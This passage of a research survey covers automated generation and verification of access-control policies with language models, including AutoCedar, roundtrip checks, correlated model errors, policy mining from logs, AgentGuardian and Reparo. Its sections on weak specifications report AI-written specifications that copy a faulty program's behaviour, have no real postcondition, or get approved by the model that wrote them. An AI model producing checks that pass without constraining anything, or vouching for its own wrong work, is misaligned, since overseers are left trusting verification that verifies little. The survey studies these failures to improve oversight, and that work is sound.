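The first needs a schema in which each user has a role. It lets members of any band download the album, including a drummer from an unrelated group. The second needs a schema that links each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, and it lets in only the band that made this album. If the reviewer approves the first schema, no later check can detect the problem, because the schema does not distinguish this band's drummer from another band's and the solver cannot construct a counterexample about the wrong drummer. In the album example, the model proposed the second schema.

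Next, the model maps out each action, listing the separate ways to get access, the conditions for each, and any restrictions that apply to all of them. Some sentences in the document are ambiguous. For example, "The producer may also download any track" could add a second way to download, or it could mean that a band member must also be the producer. The map must use one reading, which the reviewer can then reject. The map also records whether the document lists every way to get access. If this is unclear from the document, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer.

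The model then writes each sentence's condition in Cedar:

| Rule | Place in the map | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Band members may download tracks | one way to download | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download them | another way to download | `principal.isProducer` |
| Nobody may download an embargoed track | restriction on all downloads | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
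| Fans may stream released tracks | the only way to stream | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` |

The solver runs generic checks on each condition, such as whether any request can meet it. The reviewer then reads the condition in plain English next to the sentence it came from.

AutoCedar computes the plan from the approved conditions by fixed rules, without a language model. Each way to get access becomes a floor, which combines its own condition with the restrictions. If the list of ways is complete, the ceiling is simply the floors joined with "or". For downloads this gives:

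> floor 1 = band member AND NOT embargo

> floor 2 = producer AND NOT embargo

> ceiling = floor 1 OR floor 2

Streaming has one floor and a ceiling identical to it. Checking each action for runtime errors brings the total to seven checks. Because the floors and ceilings cover the same requests, only one set of permitted requests can pass. If the list of ways to gain access might be incomplete, only the restrictions become ceilings, and a policy can pass even if it lets other people download tracks that are not under embargo.

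The producer condition, `principal.isProducer`, seems to repeat the band-member mistake. It lets in anyone the app records as a producer, including the producer of somebody else's album. The AI reviewer approved it, and the final policy passed all seven checks. Vatsa and colleagues use this condition to show how corrections work. If a reviewer decides that the sentence means only this album's producer, AutoCedar sends that one sentence back to the model, adds a producer to the album's schema and recomputes the plan. The other approvals remain in place.

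### Writing a policy to fit the plan

The model now writes the policy itself. It has the schema and a plain-English summary of each floor and ceiling, and it sees the Cedar text of a check only after failing it. For each failure, AutoCedar sends back the name of the check, a counterexample if there is one, and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. The model cannot change the plan. If the model has not found a passing policy after 20 attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

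The first album policy passed every check, so Vatsa and colleagues deleted its embargo rule by hand to produce a failure. The solver returned a request in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar then sent an instruction to tighten the policy. In a run on the requirements of CyberChair, a system for managing academic conferences, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. AutoCedar sent the model an instruction to loosen the policy, and the second draft passed all 79 checks.

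For plans that AutoCedar computes, this stage does not strictly need a model, because the floors are permit rules that together form a policy that passes. The model's version can be tidier. The album policy, for example, states the embargo once as a forbid rule instead of repeating it in both floors.

CedarBench tests only the policy-writing stage, since each of its 221 tasks comes with a schema and a plan. Vatsa and colleagues made 79 of the tasks by altering example policies from Cedar's developers and wrote the other 142 by hand, covering matters such as delegation and emergency access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each satisfied all 221 plans, averaging fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 satisfied 85 plans in a single attempt without seeing them. It satisfied 94 with ordinary solver feedback and all 100 with AutoCedar's repair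 instructions.

The plan covers only the actions the document mentions. If the schema included an action for deleting tracks and the final policy let fans use it, no check in the plan would reject the rule.

### Nineteen wrong plans

Vatsa and colleagues needed policies from another source to test whether AutoCedar's own plans are right. They designed rules for 43 kinds of application, with some help from a language model, and combined them into 200 structured specifications. An ordinary program compiled each specification into a gold policy and schema, and a language model rewrote the specification as an English requirement. AutoCedar received the English requirement and the schema but not the gold policy.

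AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases. All 197 policies passed their own plans, but only 178 permitted exactly the same requests as the gold policy. In each of the other 19 cases, the plan itself conflicted with the gold policy:

| Fault in the plan | Cases |
|---|---|
| A floor demanded access that the gold policy denies | 16 |
| A ceiling excluded access that the gold policy allows | 2 |
| Both | 1 |

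In 17 of the 19 cases, therefore, the plan forced the policy to grant too much access. The payment example shows how this can happen. Suppose the finance department writes its rules as separate sentences:

1. Finance managers may pay approved invoices.
2. They may also pay any invoice from the corporate network.
3. Payments are allowed only during business hours.
4. All other payments are denied.

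The third sentence should restrict both ways to pay. If the model attaches it only to the first, AutoCedar computes these floors:

> floor 1 = manager AND approved AND hours

> floor 2 = manager AND network

The ceiling is floor 1 OR floor 2, which is exactly policy B. Every condition matches its sentence, so a reviewer who checked only the conditions would miss the mistake, which is in the map. If the model then wrote the correct policy A, that policy would fail the second floor, with a payment outside business hours as the counterexample. AutoCedar would then prompt the model to loosen the policy.

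Because AutoCedar computes the ceiling from the floors, a missing condition raises both by the same amount, so the ceiling cannot expose the mistake as a separately written one could.

GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used here, matched the gold policy in 132 of 200 cases when it wrote policies directly from the same requirements and schemas. AutoCedar matched it in 178, a large improvement, but it also uses many more model calls. Both methods received the correct schema, so the test could not reveal schema mistakes like the band-member role. In a few cases, the English requirements may also have differed from the gold policy, and a policy from AutoCedar that didn't match might then have been correct.

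### Three real requirements documents

Vatsa and colleagues also tested the methods on three requirements documents written for real or realistic systems: IBM's course registration, CyberChair, and the healthcare system iTrust. None of the documents had a schema, so each method had to generate its own. They derived 316 requests with expected decisions from rules that other researchers had marked in the documents, and encoded each request by hand for each schema. A schema that lacks a detail, such as who is responsible for a patient, cannot express requests that depend on it.

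| Document | Requests | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| CyberChair | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| iTrust | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |

AutoCedar correctly decided 268 of the 270 requests it could express. If requests that a method could not express count as failures, AutoCedar succeeded on 85% of all requests and direct generation on 34%. Most of the difference comes from iTrust, where direct generation produced a schema with general-purpose resources and broad actions. That schema could express nearly every request but lost the distinctions that determine who gets access.

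Unlike the comparison with gold policies, this test covers only the chosen requests, so a policy could pass it and still wrongly allow a request that nobody thought to test. Vatsa and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to use their own judgement to turn the marked rules into requests.

AutoCedar has not yet been evaluated with people approving the pieces. A person who knows the business might catch mistakes that an AI reviewer misses, or might approve a long series of plausible conditions too quickly. The prose in the 200 gold cases is also more explicit than real requirements documents, because a language model wrote it from complete specifications. The 89% success rate is therefore probably higher than AutoCedar would achieve on a typical company document.

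### An AI judge beside the generic checks

A simpler design omits the plan and asks a second model whether the policy fits the original text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that writes Cedar rules from an AI agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and an organisation's policy documents. A "hard critic" checks syntax and schema and looks for contradictions and vacuous rules. A "soft critic", a language model with a scoring guide, assesses whether the rules match the original text. Both critics send their objections back to the model that writes the rules.

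Mondl and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs of agents that work with electronic medical records. Another research team had written an 88-rule safety policy for these agents and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the whole policy, had Claude Opus 4.7 add constraints taken from the other team's code, and replayed the recordings to see which runs the rules would block.

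On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 30% to 58% of runs, depending on which tools and safeguards the agent had. On tasks designed to manipulate the agent, they blocked 72% to 86%. Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-programmed ones. For agents with the most basic tools on ordinary tasks, their block rate is lower than the other team's rate of unsafe runs (30.3% against 39.0%), although they describe it as consistently higher.

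These figures count how often the rules fire, and a rule can fire on an action that should be allowed. The problem is clearest in runs where the agent tried to change a record. With the most basic tools, the rules blocked all 89 such runs on ordinary tasks. A policy that forbade all changes to records would score just as well on this measure.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. If nobody was available to confirm anything in the recorded runs, the second rule would block every change, whether or not it was dangerous. A replay also cannot show whether a blocked agent would have asked for confirmation and then finished its task. To find out whether the rules match the policy, someone would have to decide which blocked actions the policy prohibits.

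### Translating there and back

Another substitute for a specification is to translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. If the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one translation changed the meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model did each translation in a separate call, with no memory of the others, and the solver Z3 checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

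When they were not, a model examined all the texts, found the first faulty translation and repaired it. This loop ran up to three times.

| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed the fault to the first translation. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

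Some of the improvement is weak evidence about the first formula, which is the one a system would use. Claude attributed the disagreement to the last translation in more than half of its diagnoses. Repairing that translation changes only the second formula, so the two can come to agree without any change to the first.

Agreement also does not guarantee that either formula matches the rule. Suppose a model misreads the payment sentence and writes policy B. An accurate translation back into English would be "managers may pay approved invoices in business hours, and any invoice from the corporate network". Translating that sentence into logic gives policy B again, so the solver reports that the formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues make the general point that if the first translation drops a condition, both the English version and the second formula will lack it too.

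An independent language program compared the original rules with the English back-translations. For rules that passed, it classed about 16% of the back-translations as unrelated to the original or contradicting it, compared with 29% for rules that failed. The program is unreliable on legal text, so these percentages are not error rates, but they suggest that the solver's verdict carries some information. One of the researchers also checked a small sample and found a minor fault in 1 of 14 passing formulas and 3 of 11 failing ones. The other eight failing formulas were faithful, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms.

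The English back-translation is useful even without the last step, because a judge can compare it with the original requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to look for faulty specifications. One model describes the formal text in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removes the last. The description mentions the last element, so the judge detects the mismatch.

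Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. For program specifications in the language Dafny, a judge that saw the requirement and the formal text together scored 84.0, or 88.9 with guidance on what to look for. The two-step method scored 93.1. When the describing model could see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points across the four formal languages they tested, probably because the model described what it expected to find.

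The method helps weaker judges most. When judges also saw the formal text, the strongest one did about as well in a single step with the same guidance. The researchers or earlier benchmark designers had planted most of the faults, and planted faults may be easier to spot than a natural misreading of "unless".

### When author and checker share a misreading

A checker catches a model's misreading only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a model misreads 10 of every 100 sentences it turns into policies, and a checker also misreads 10. If their errors are independent, they will both misread about one sentence in 100. If the checker repeats six of the model's misreadings, six wrong policies will pass. Adding more checkers with the same tendency does little to reduce this correlated error.

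*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

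The 60% figure does not directly apply to access policies or to current models, but studies of other tasks have found similar evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models that grade work against a scoring guide with a different kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors, even when told to pay attention to negation and scope, which Policy B gets wrong.

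A model from another company can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Song also could not verify some of the records of the first model's reviews.

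In Mondl and colleagues' system, the rule-writing model and the judge are both versions of Google's Gemini. AutoCedar can use a different model for each role, and it brings in a reviewer from another model family if disputes over the map persist.

A specification can also pick up an error from the program it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave each program and its requirement to three models, without saying the program was wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against. A faulty program should fail when checked against a faithful specification.

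Only about a quarter of the attempts clearly produced one. The faulty program passed in 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 74 of these, the specification was too weak to exclude the error, and in the other 111 it required the program's wrong behaviour. The second problem caused 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes. The exact split is uncertain because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement.

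AutoCedar avoids this particular problem by fixing the plan before the model writes the policy. If a company instead shows a model policy B and asks it to "write some checks for this policy", the model may conclude that midnight payments from the office are intended and write a floor that requires them.

### Specifications that are true but too weak

There is more evidence about AI-written specifications from work on AI-written verified code than from access control. A specification for code usually includes a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the program's result. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose postcondition requires the output to be in increasing order. Every correct sorting program satisfies this postcondition, but so does a program that always returns an empty list, because the postcondition doesn't require the output to contain the same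 items as the input.

In the weakest case, the AI writes no specification of what the program should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier research system with Claude Opus 4.7 and used it to write verified programs for a standard set of coding problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed little more than that they would finish and not break Dafny's basic rules. Most of the programs were nevertheless correct, and 92.6% passed the problem set's basic tests. The model was following the system's example prompt, which had no postcondition either.

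Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires a postcondition for every component and checks that it refers to the separate specification. The system catches missing specifications but not weak ones. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

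On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of this system's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain some failures.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They then tested each specification on known right and wrong answers, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, specified 77.8% of the problems correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%. It would have scored 76.6% without the tests that a specification must reject, because many of its specifications accepted everything they should but also some things they should have rejected.

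Solving a problem and specifying it turned out to be different skills. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems they examined for which it had written a wrong specification. It was also a poor judge of its own work, approving 49 of 191 specifications that tests had shown to be wrong. Newer models have overtaken those tested, so these figures are probably out of date.

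A specification can also be too weak and too strong at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a program that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier accepts the program even though the AI-written specification does not usefully constrain what happens to capital letters and excludes valid inputs such as "+".

People who read successful results by hand find similar faults. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that, in a small sample, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Careful reading takes time. For *KaPilot* (2026), two verification specialists spent more than 30 hours judging whether AI-written specifications that had already passed a verifier were good or bad.

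Tests with known answers take less effort. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) adds examples of wrong results that a specification must reject. If the verifier accepts one, the model has to try again. The researchers tried this on four faulty specifications, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all of them.

Contest problems come with thousands of such answers, written by people who knew what the program should do. A finance department has no such collection for its payment policy, so it would have to supply the examples itself, including the midnight payment that policy B allows.

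## Inferring policies from code, logs and past behaviour

The finance department may have no list of right and wrong payments, but it has a log of past payments and the code that handled them. Specification mining infers a rule from a system's past behaviour and treats it as the rule the system should follow. People using this method don't have to write the rule themselves, but they must assume that the system mostly behaved correctly.

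### Common behaviour as a guide

Ammons, Bodík and Larus developed this approach for programs in *Mining Specifications* (2002). In one of their examples, a server opens a socket (an endpoint for network connections), uses it and closes it, but under one condition a bug makes the server stop without closing it. Their tool records the program's calls, groups those that concern the same object, and learns a chart of which calls may follow which. It then removes paths that appear in few recordings. If most runs close the socket, the chart requires closing it, and a verifier could find the bug by checking every path through the code against the chart.

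The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, gives the maxim behind this as "Common behavior is correct behavior". An assumption like this is necessary because examples alone cannot determine a rule. If the recordings may contain mistakes, they are compatible with any rule. Even if they are all correct, they fit both a rule that allows only the recorded sequences and one that also allows many others.

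Ammons and colleagues tried to learn a rule about copying and pasting between windows. The rule is that a program claiming ownership of selected text must pass on the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. Their tool could not learn this rule from recordings of all the programs, because several of them broke it. It succeeded after an expert went through 16 programs one at a time and left out five. Two of the five had bugs, and the other three used the mechanism for a harmless purpose that the written rule did not allow for.

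Another early tool, Daikon, learns relationships between values, such as "x is less than y whenever this procedure starts". If no invoice in the recorded runs exceeded 9,400, such a tool could infer a limit of 9,400 that nobody had set. Gabel and Su observe in *Testing Mined Specifications* that mining tools commonly produce such false specifications, because generalising from observations is not sound reasoning.

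### A log that fits both payment policies

Policy mining applies the same idea to access control. Suppose the finance department wants to replace the checks inside an old payment program with a Cedar policy. The program's log contains five requests, all from finance managers:

| Request | Business hours | Invoice approved | Corporate network | Old program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | allow |
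| 2 | yes | yes | no | allow |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | allow |
| 4 | yes | no | no | deny |
| 5 | no | yes | no | deny |

Policies A and B both reproduce all five decisions, just as they both passed the tester's five hand-written tests. To separate them, the log would need an entry from the corporate network outside business hours:

| Request | Business hours | Invoice approved | Corporate network | If denied | If allowed |
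|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | no | yes | only A fits | only B fits |

The sixth request would show which rule the old program followed, but the department may have wanted a different one. If the old program has the same mistake as policy B, the log will contain an allowed midnight payment, and a mining algorithm that fits the log perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

### Covering the log without granting too much

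The task is harder when the log contains only allowed requests. A policy that allowed exactly those requests would block every future payment, because the company pays each invoice only once. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) therefore let a mined policy grant some permissions that do not appear in the log, which they call over-assignments. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate rule that covers the most log entries not yet covered. Its measure of rule quality weighs over-assignments against other aspects of the rule.

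Suppose the log holds 100 payments by finance managers, all in business hours. Of these, 97 were for approved invoices, some from the corporate network and some from elsewhere. The other three were for unapproved invoices and came from the corporate network. The log then covers three of the eight combinations of hours, approval and network, and several policies are plausible:

| Policy | Logged payments allowed | Unlogged combinations allowed | Conditions in the policy |
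|---|---|---|---|
| manager AND hours AND approved | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| policy A | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| manager AND hours | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| policy B, merged into one rule | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| manager | 100 | 5 | 1 |

An algorithm that dismisses rare entries as noise would choose the first policy and lose the network exception. One that favours short rules might choose "manager AND hours", which would let managers pay unapproved invoices from home. One that heavily penalises allowing access that does not appear in the log would choose policy A, which is correct for this company. The same penalty would produce the wrong policy for a company that had just hired a night shift whose payments were not yet in the log.

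Real logs can leave out most possible requests. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) describes experiments with logs that held only about 7% of them. The policies mined from these logs correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests in every case, and 80% in some. The paper presents such tools as a way to help administrators, not replace them. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) treats every mined policy as imperfect, and weighs the security risk of excess access against the work of correcting missing access.

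### Common mistakes and rare needs

Logs can systematically mislead because they contain access that somebody granted by mistake and omit access that people need but have not yet used. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) criticises earlier mining methods for being unable to handle logs from systems that gave people too many or too few permissions.

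Ignoring rare entries removes mistakes only if the mistakes are rare. If policy B has been in force for a year, managers may have got used to paying bills from the office in the evening, and hundreds of such payments would look like normal business.

Emergencies cause the opposite problem. In the payment scenario of Zhou and colleagues, every request also records whether somebody has declared an emergency, although no rule uses this information. If nobody declared an emergency for three months, the value would be "no" in every log entry from that period. The log would then fit both a policy that ignores emergencies and one that stops all payments as soon as somebody declares one.

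A rare mistake can't be told from a rare need by how often each appears in a log. A midnight payment to a plumber during a flood may look the same in the log as one made by a dishonest manager. Someone who knows what happened has to decide which one the policy should allow.

### Ninety days of activity on AWS

IAM Access Analyzer, the AWS service that checks edited policies for new or public access, can also draft policies from logs. AWS announced this feature in *IAM Access Analyzer makes it easier to implement least privilege permissions* (2021). An administrator picks a user or a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and a period of up to 90 days. The service searches CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, and drafts a template with the permissions that the user or role used in that period.

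A job that runs once a year will usually fall outside the 90 days. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* recommends choosing the shortest possible period so that the service finishes sooner, but a shorter period is also more likely to miss something the application needs.

Some permissions are missing from the template no matter how long a period the logs cover. CloudTrail does not track `iam:PassRole`, which lets a user hand a role to an AWS service, so the template never includes it. The policy-generation service also cannot identify individual actions in data events, such as those from Amazon's S3 storage. For some other services, it lists only that the user or role used them, and the administrator has to add the actions.

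The log can show which kinds of action an application needs, but the administrator must still decide which resources it may act on and name them in the template's placeholders. The service reviews denied actions as well as successful ones, so the template may include actions that the old policy did not allow.

Another method starts from an existing policy and uses the log only to tighten it. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues use an application's access history to compute the least permissive local change to a policy in AWS's older policy language. Restricter uses logs to tighten Cedar policies. With this method, a misleading log cannot grant access that the existing policy didn't already allow.

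Tightening could even repair policy B. If no manager had ever paid a bill from the office at night, a tool might restrict the network rule to business hours, which would produce policy A. A single midnight payment in the log could prevent this. By the same reasoning, the tool would remove an emergency permission that nobody had needed so far.

### Learning from an agent's trial runs

A new AI agent has no history, but its developers can create one. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, have users run an agent on valid inputs during a staging period while their system records its tool calls. The system then derives a policy in three steps:

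1. It turns each call into a list of 150 numbers that represent its inputs and circumstances, and groups similar calls.
2. For each group, it derives ranges for values such as the time of day and text patterns for inputs such as file names. A language model merges overlapping patterns.
3. It builds a chart of which tools followed which.

Once the agent is in service, each call has to fit one of the groups and follow an order in the chart. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging. They suggest removing rare inputs by setting a minimum frequency or having IT staff review them.

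Abaev and colleagues print an example policy for a research agent's file-reading tool. It allows calls only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, which they describe as normal working hours. The exact times come from the staged runs. If a user asked for a summary at 20:30, the policy would block the agent from reading the file, although nobody had decided that the agent should stop work at 20:25.

The same policy restricts file names with this pattern:

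```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

Abaev and colleagues explain that the pattern limits the agent to text files in the folders `Cars` and `AI`. But the vertical bars separate three alternatives, and the third, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces, so the pattern as printed also accepts `./Payroll/salaries.txt`. The third alternative makes the other two redundant, so a check for shadowed rules would have pointed to the problem.

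The evaluation covered a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, the system learned from 60 ordinary runs and was then tested on 40 more and on 10 with misleading inputs. It caught 18 of the 20 runs with misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the others departed from the workflows seen in staging. Some of the misleading inputs were crude, such as an email address with two @ signs, so a careful attacker might get through more often.

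More runs made the policies stricter. For the file-writing tool, the pattern inferred from ten runs accepted any text, while the one inferred from 60 runs was much narrower. But Abaev and colleagues concede that no practical number of runs can cover every valid input. They also found that when a weaker language model ran the agent, the recordings included its planning errors, which made the policies worse.

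### Drafting policies from a code repository

Code and documentation can contain rules that nobody has needed yet. *Reparo*, from October 2026, describes a system that drafts policies from a project's source code, comments and documentation. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested it on 228 public repositories that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. OpenFGA is a language that derives access from relationships, such as who owns a document.

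One repository contains a bookstore application whose documentation states that publishers can view their own books but does not define "own". The schema gives each book an owner, and the code sets the owner to the publisher's username. Together these support the condition `principal == resource.owner`. A comment elsewhere in the code adds an exception that lets a publisher named Dante view a particular book belonging to William.

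Reparo first searches the repository for passages related to access control and removes any text from the developers' own policy. Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro then drafts a new policy from these passages. If the passages conflict, the model's instructions give priority to what the code does. The policy language's validator checks the draft, and the model gets a few attempts to repair any errors.

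A model from another company, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2, writes tests from the same passages. Each test is a request with an expected decision. Reparo runs the tests on the drafted policy, and the share of matching decisions is the policy's agreement score. In the table, the ranges cover the different combinations of models:

| Language | Repositories | Developers' own policies that failed validation | Generated policies valid after repair | Agreement with tests | Sampled tests that reviewers confirmed |
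|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 53 | 55.7% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| OpenFGA | 75 | 40.6% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Rego | 100 | 52.7% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

The researchers conclude from the high failure rates that the developers' policies cannot serve as a reference. The rates do not mean that half of these policies let the wrong people in. In one monitoring platform, four policy files failed only because a small configuration file was missing, and adding it made them valid. The rates also use different units, single statements for Cedar and whole models for OpenFGA.

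OpenFGA's agreement is high partly because its tests are easier. About 82% of them depend on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depend on six or more. Even combined, the tests from both test-writing models exercised only 71% to 75% of the rules in the generated Cedar policies.

In 20 of the Cedar repositories, the developers' policies were entirely valid and could decide every test request. Claude's generated policies made the same decision as the developers' on 86.5% of requests, and DeepSeek's did on 83.9%. Where the decisions differed, the comparison cannot show which policy is right.

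Inferring policies from code, comments and documentation together seems to help. On 12 Cedar repositories, DeepSeek's policies reached 91.9% agreement when it used all three, but 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. Some of this difference was inevitable because the tests drew on all three sources, so a policy based only on code was unlikely to pass a test based on the documentation.

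A full run takes about five minutes and costs between $0.55 and $1.57 per repository, so a team that has no written access rules can get a first draft of them cheaply.

### Two models, one repository

Reparo uses different models for the policy and the tests because a model tends to favour output that resembles its own. Models from different companies still share some errors, and even two models with no errors in common would rely on the same repository.

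Suppose a repository is wrong about 8 out of 100 access decisions, and both models reproduce all eight errors. On the other 92 decisions, each model makes five mistakes that the other doesn't. The policy and the tests then agree on 90 decisions, including the eight wrong ones. If the developers resolve every disagreement correctly, agreement rises to 100%, but the same eight decisions are still wrong.

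Similarly, the repository for a document management application in the study lacked the information needed for one of the developers' rules, and neither model's policy included that rule. Both policies still matched GPT-5.4's tests on all 26 requests, and the tests exercised every rule in the policies. GPT-5.4 could not test for the missing rule because the passages it received contained no trace of it.

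In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it, and it passed every test. The researchers regard this as a sensible generalisation, which the album's name supports. But the models' input never included the name JoePublic, so neither the policy nor the tests could have preserved a restriction to that user. A solver comparing the new rule with the old one would have returned a request from another user as a counterexample.

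Reparo's handling of disagreements between policies and tests can also hide errors they share. When a policy fails a test, Reparo first rechecks the test by having the test-writing model work out the expected decision again. It does not recheck tests that the policy passes from the start. In the bookstore, the expected decision in one test was to deny Dante access to William's book, but the policy allowed it. When the model rechecked the test, it took account of the comment about Dante and changed the expected decision to "allow". If the comment was left over from an old experiment, the policy and the test are now both wrong.

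Human reviewers checked 390 of the tests, but they used the same repository passages and could see the generated policy. Their confirmation rates of 91.5% to 96.9% are good evidence that the tests follow from the repository. But the reviewers had not written the applications, so they could not know whether a comment was out of date or a line of code was a mistake.

If the old payment program's code contained policy B's mistake, Reparo could draft policy B, because its instructions favour the code over the documentation. Tests written by a model that also relied on the code would require the midnight payment to succeed. The program's log would not independently confirm the policy either, because it records decisions made by the same code. The finance director could recognise the mistake without reading the code, the tests or the log.

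## How people can check what a policy allows

The finance director can choose between policies A and B without reading Cedar, by deciding whether a finance manager in the office should be allowed to pay an invoice outside business hours. Policy A blocks that payment and policy B allows it. Zhou and colleagues point out that every request that exposes policy B's fault is of this kind. But someone has to think to ask the director about such a payment, and some ways of presenting a policy make that much more likely than others.

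### Judging concrete requests

When there are two candidate policies, for instance because two language models translated the same sentence differently, a solver can search for a request that one allows and the other denies. A person then decides whether that request should be allowed.

One answer from the director may not determine the whole policy. If the solver returns a midnight payment from the office for an unapproved invoice and the director rejects it, that rules out policy B. But the director might still want managers in the office to pay *approved* invoices at night, which policy A forbids. Only another request, with an approved invoice, would show whether the director wants this.

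*Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes an Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against formal rules. To do this, the service first translates the answers into logic, and the translations can differ. For example, "5%" might become 5 or 0.05. If different translations lead to different verdicts, the service shows the user scenarios in which they diverge. This comparison can't reveal a misreading that all the translations share.

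Users can also write tests, each with the verdict they expect. In Amazon's example, a chatbot tells a part-time employee who has worked there for eight months that they qualify for parental leave. The user expects the service to reject this answer, but the service accepts it because no rule excludes part-time staff. The service then proposes a new rule, shows how every saved test would come out before and after the change, and applies the rule only if the user accepts it.

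Amazon tells users they can accept "with confidence" if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. A short list of tests doesn't justify that confidence. Policies A and B both passed the five tests that a careful tester wrote for the payment rule.

### Reading the rules

Vatsa and colleagues, who developed AutoCedar, had 14 participants compare two Cedar policies by reading excerpts from them alongside a requirement and an access request. AutoCedar had produced one policy, and a language model had written the other directly. Without knowing which was which, participants picked the policy that handled the request better.

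Participants preferred AutoCedar's policy in 82 of 98 answers and the other policy in 8, and chose a tie or neither in the remaining 8. They preferred AutoCedar's policy more often for a healthcare system (52 of 56 answers) than for a gradebook (30 of 42).

Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that these answers do not show that AutoCedar's policies were correct. A reader can prefer the better of two wrong policies, and a forbid rule outside the excerpt could reverse the decision on a request. In their explanations, participants favoured policies that made the relevant limits explicit. Policy B can look explicit too, because it has one rule for the ordinary case and another for the exception, in the same order as the original sentence. Some readers might well prefer it to the nested condition in policy A.

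### Summaries of everything allowed

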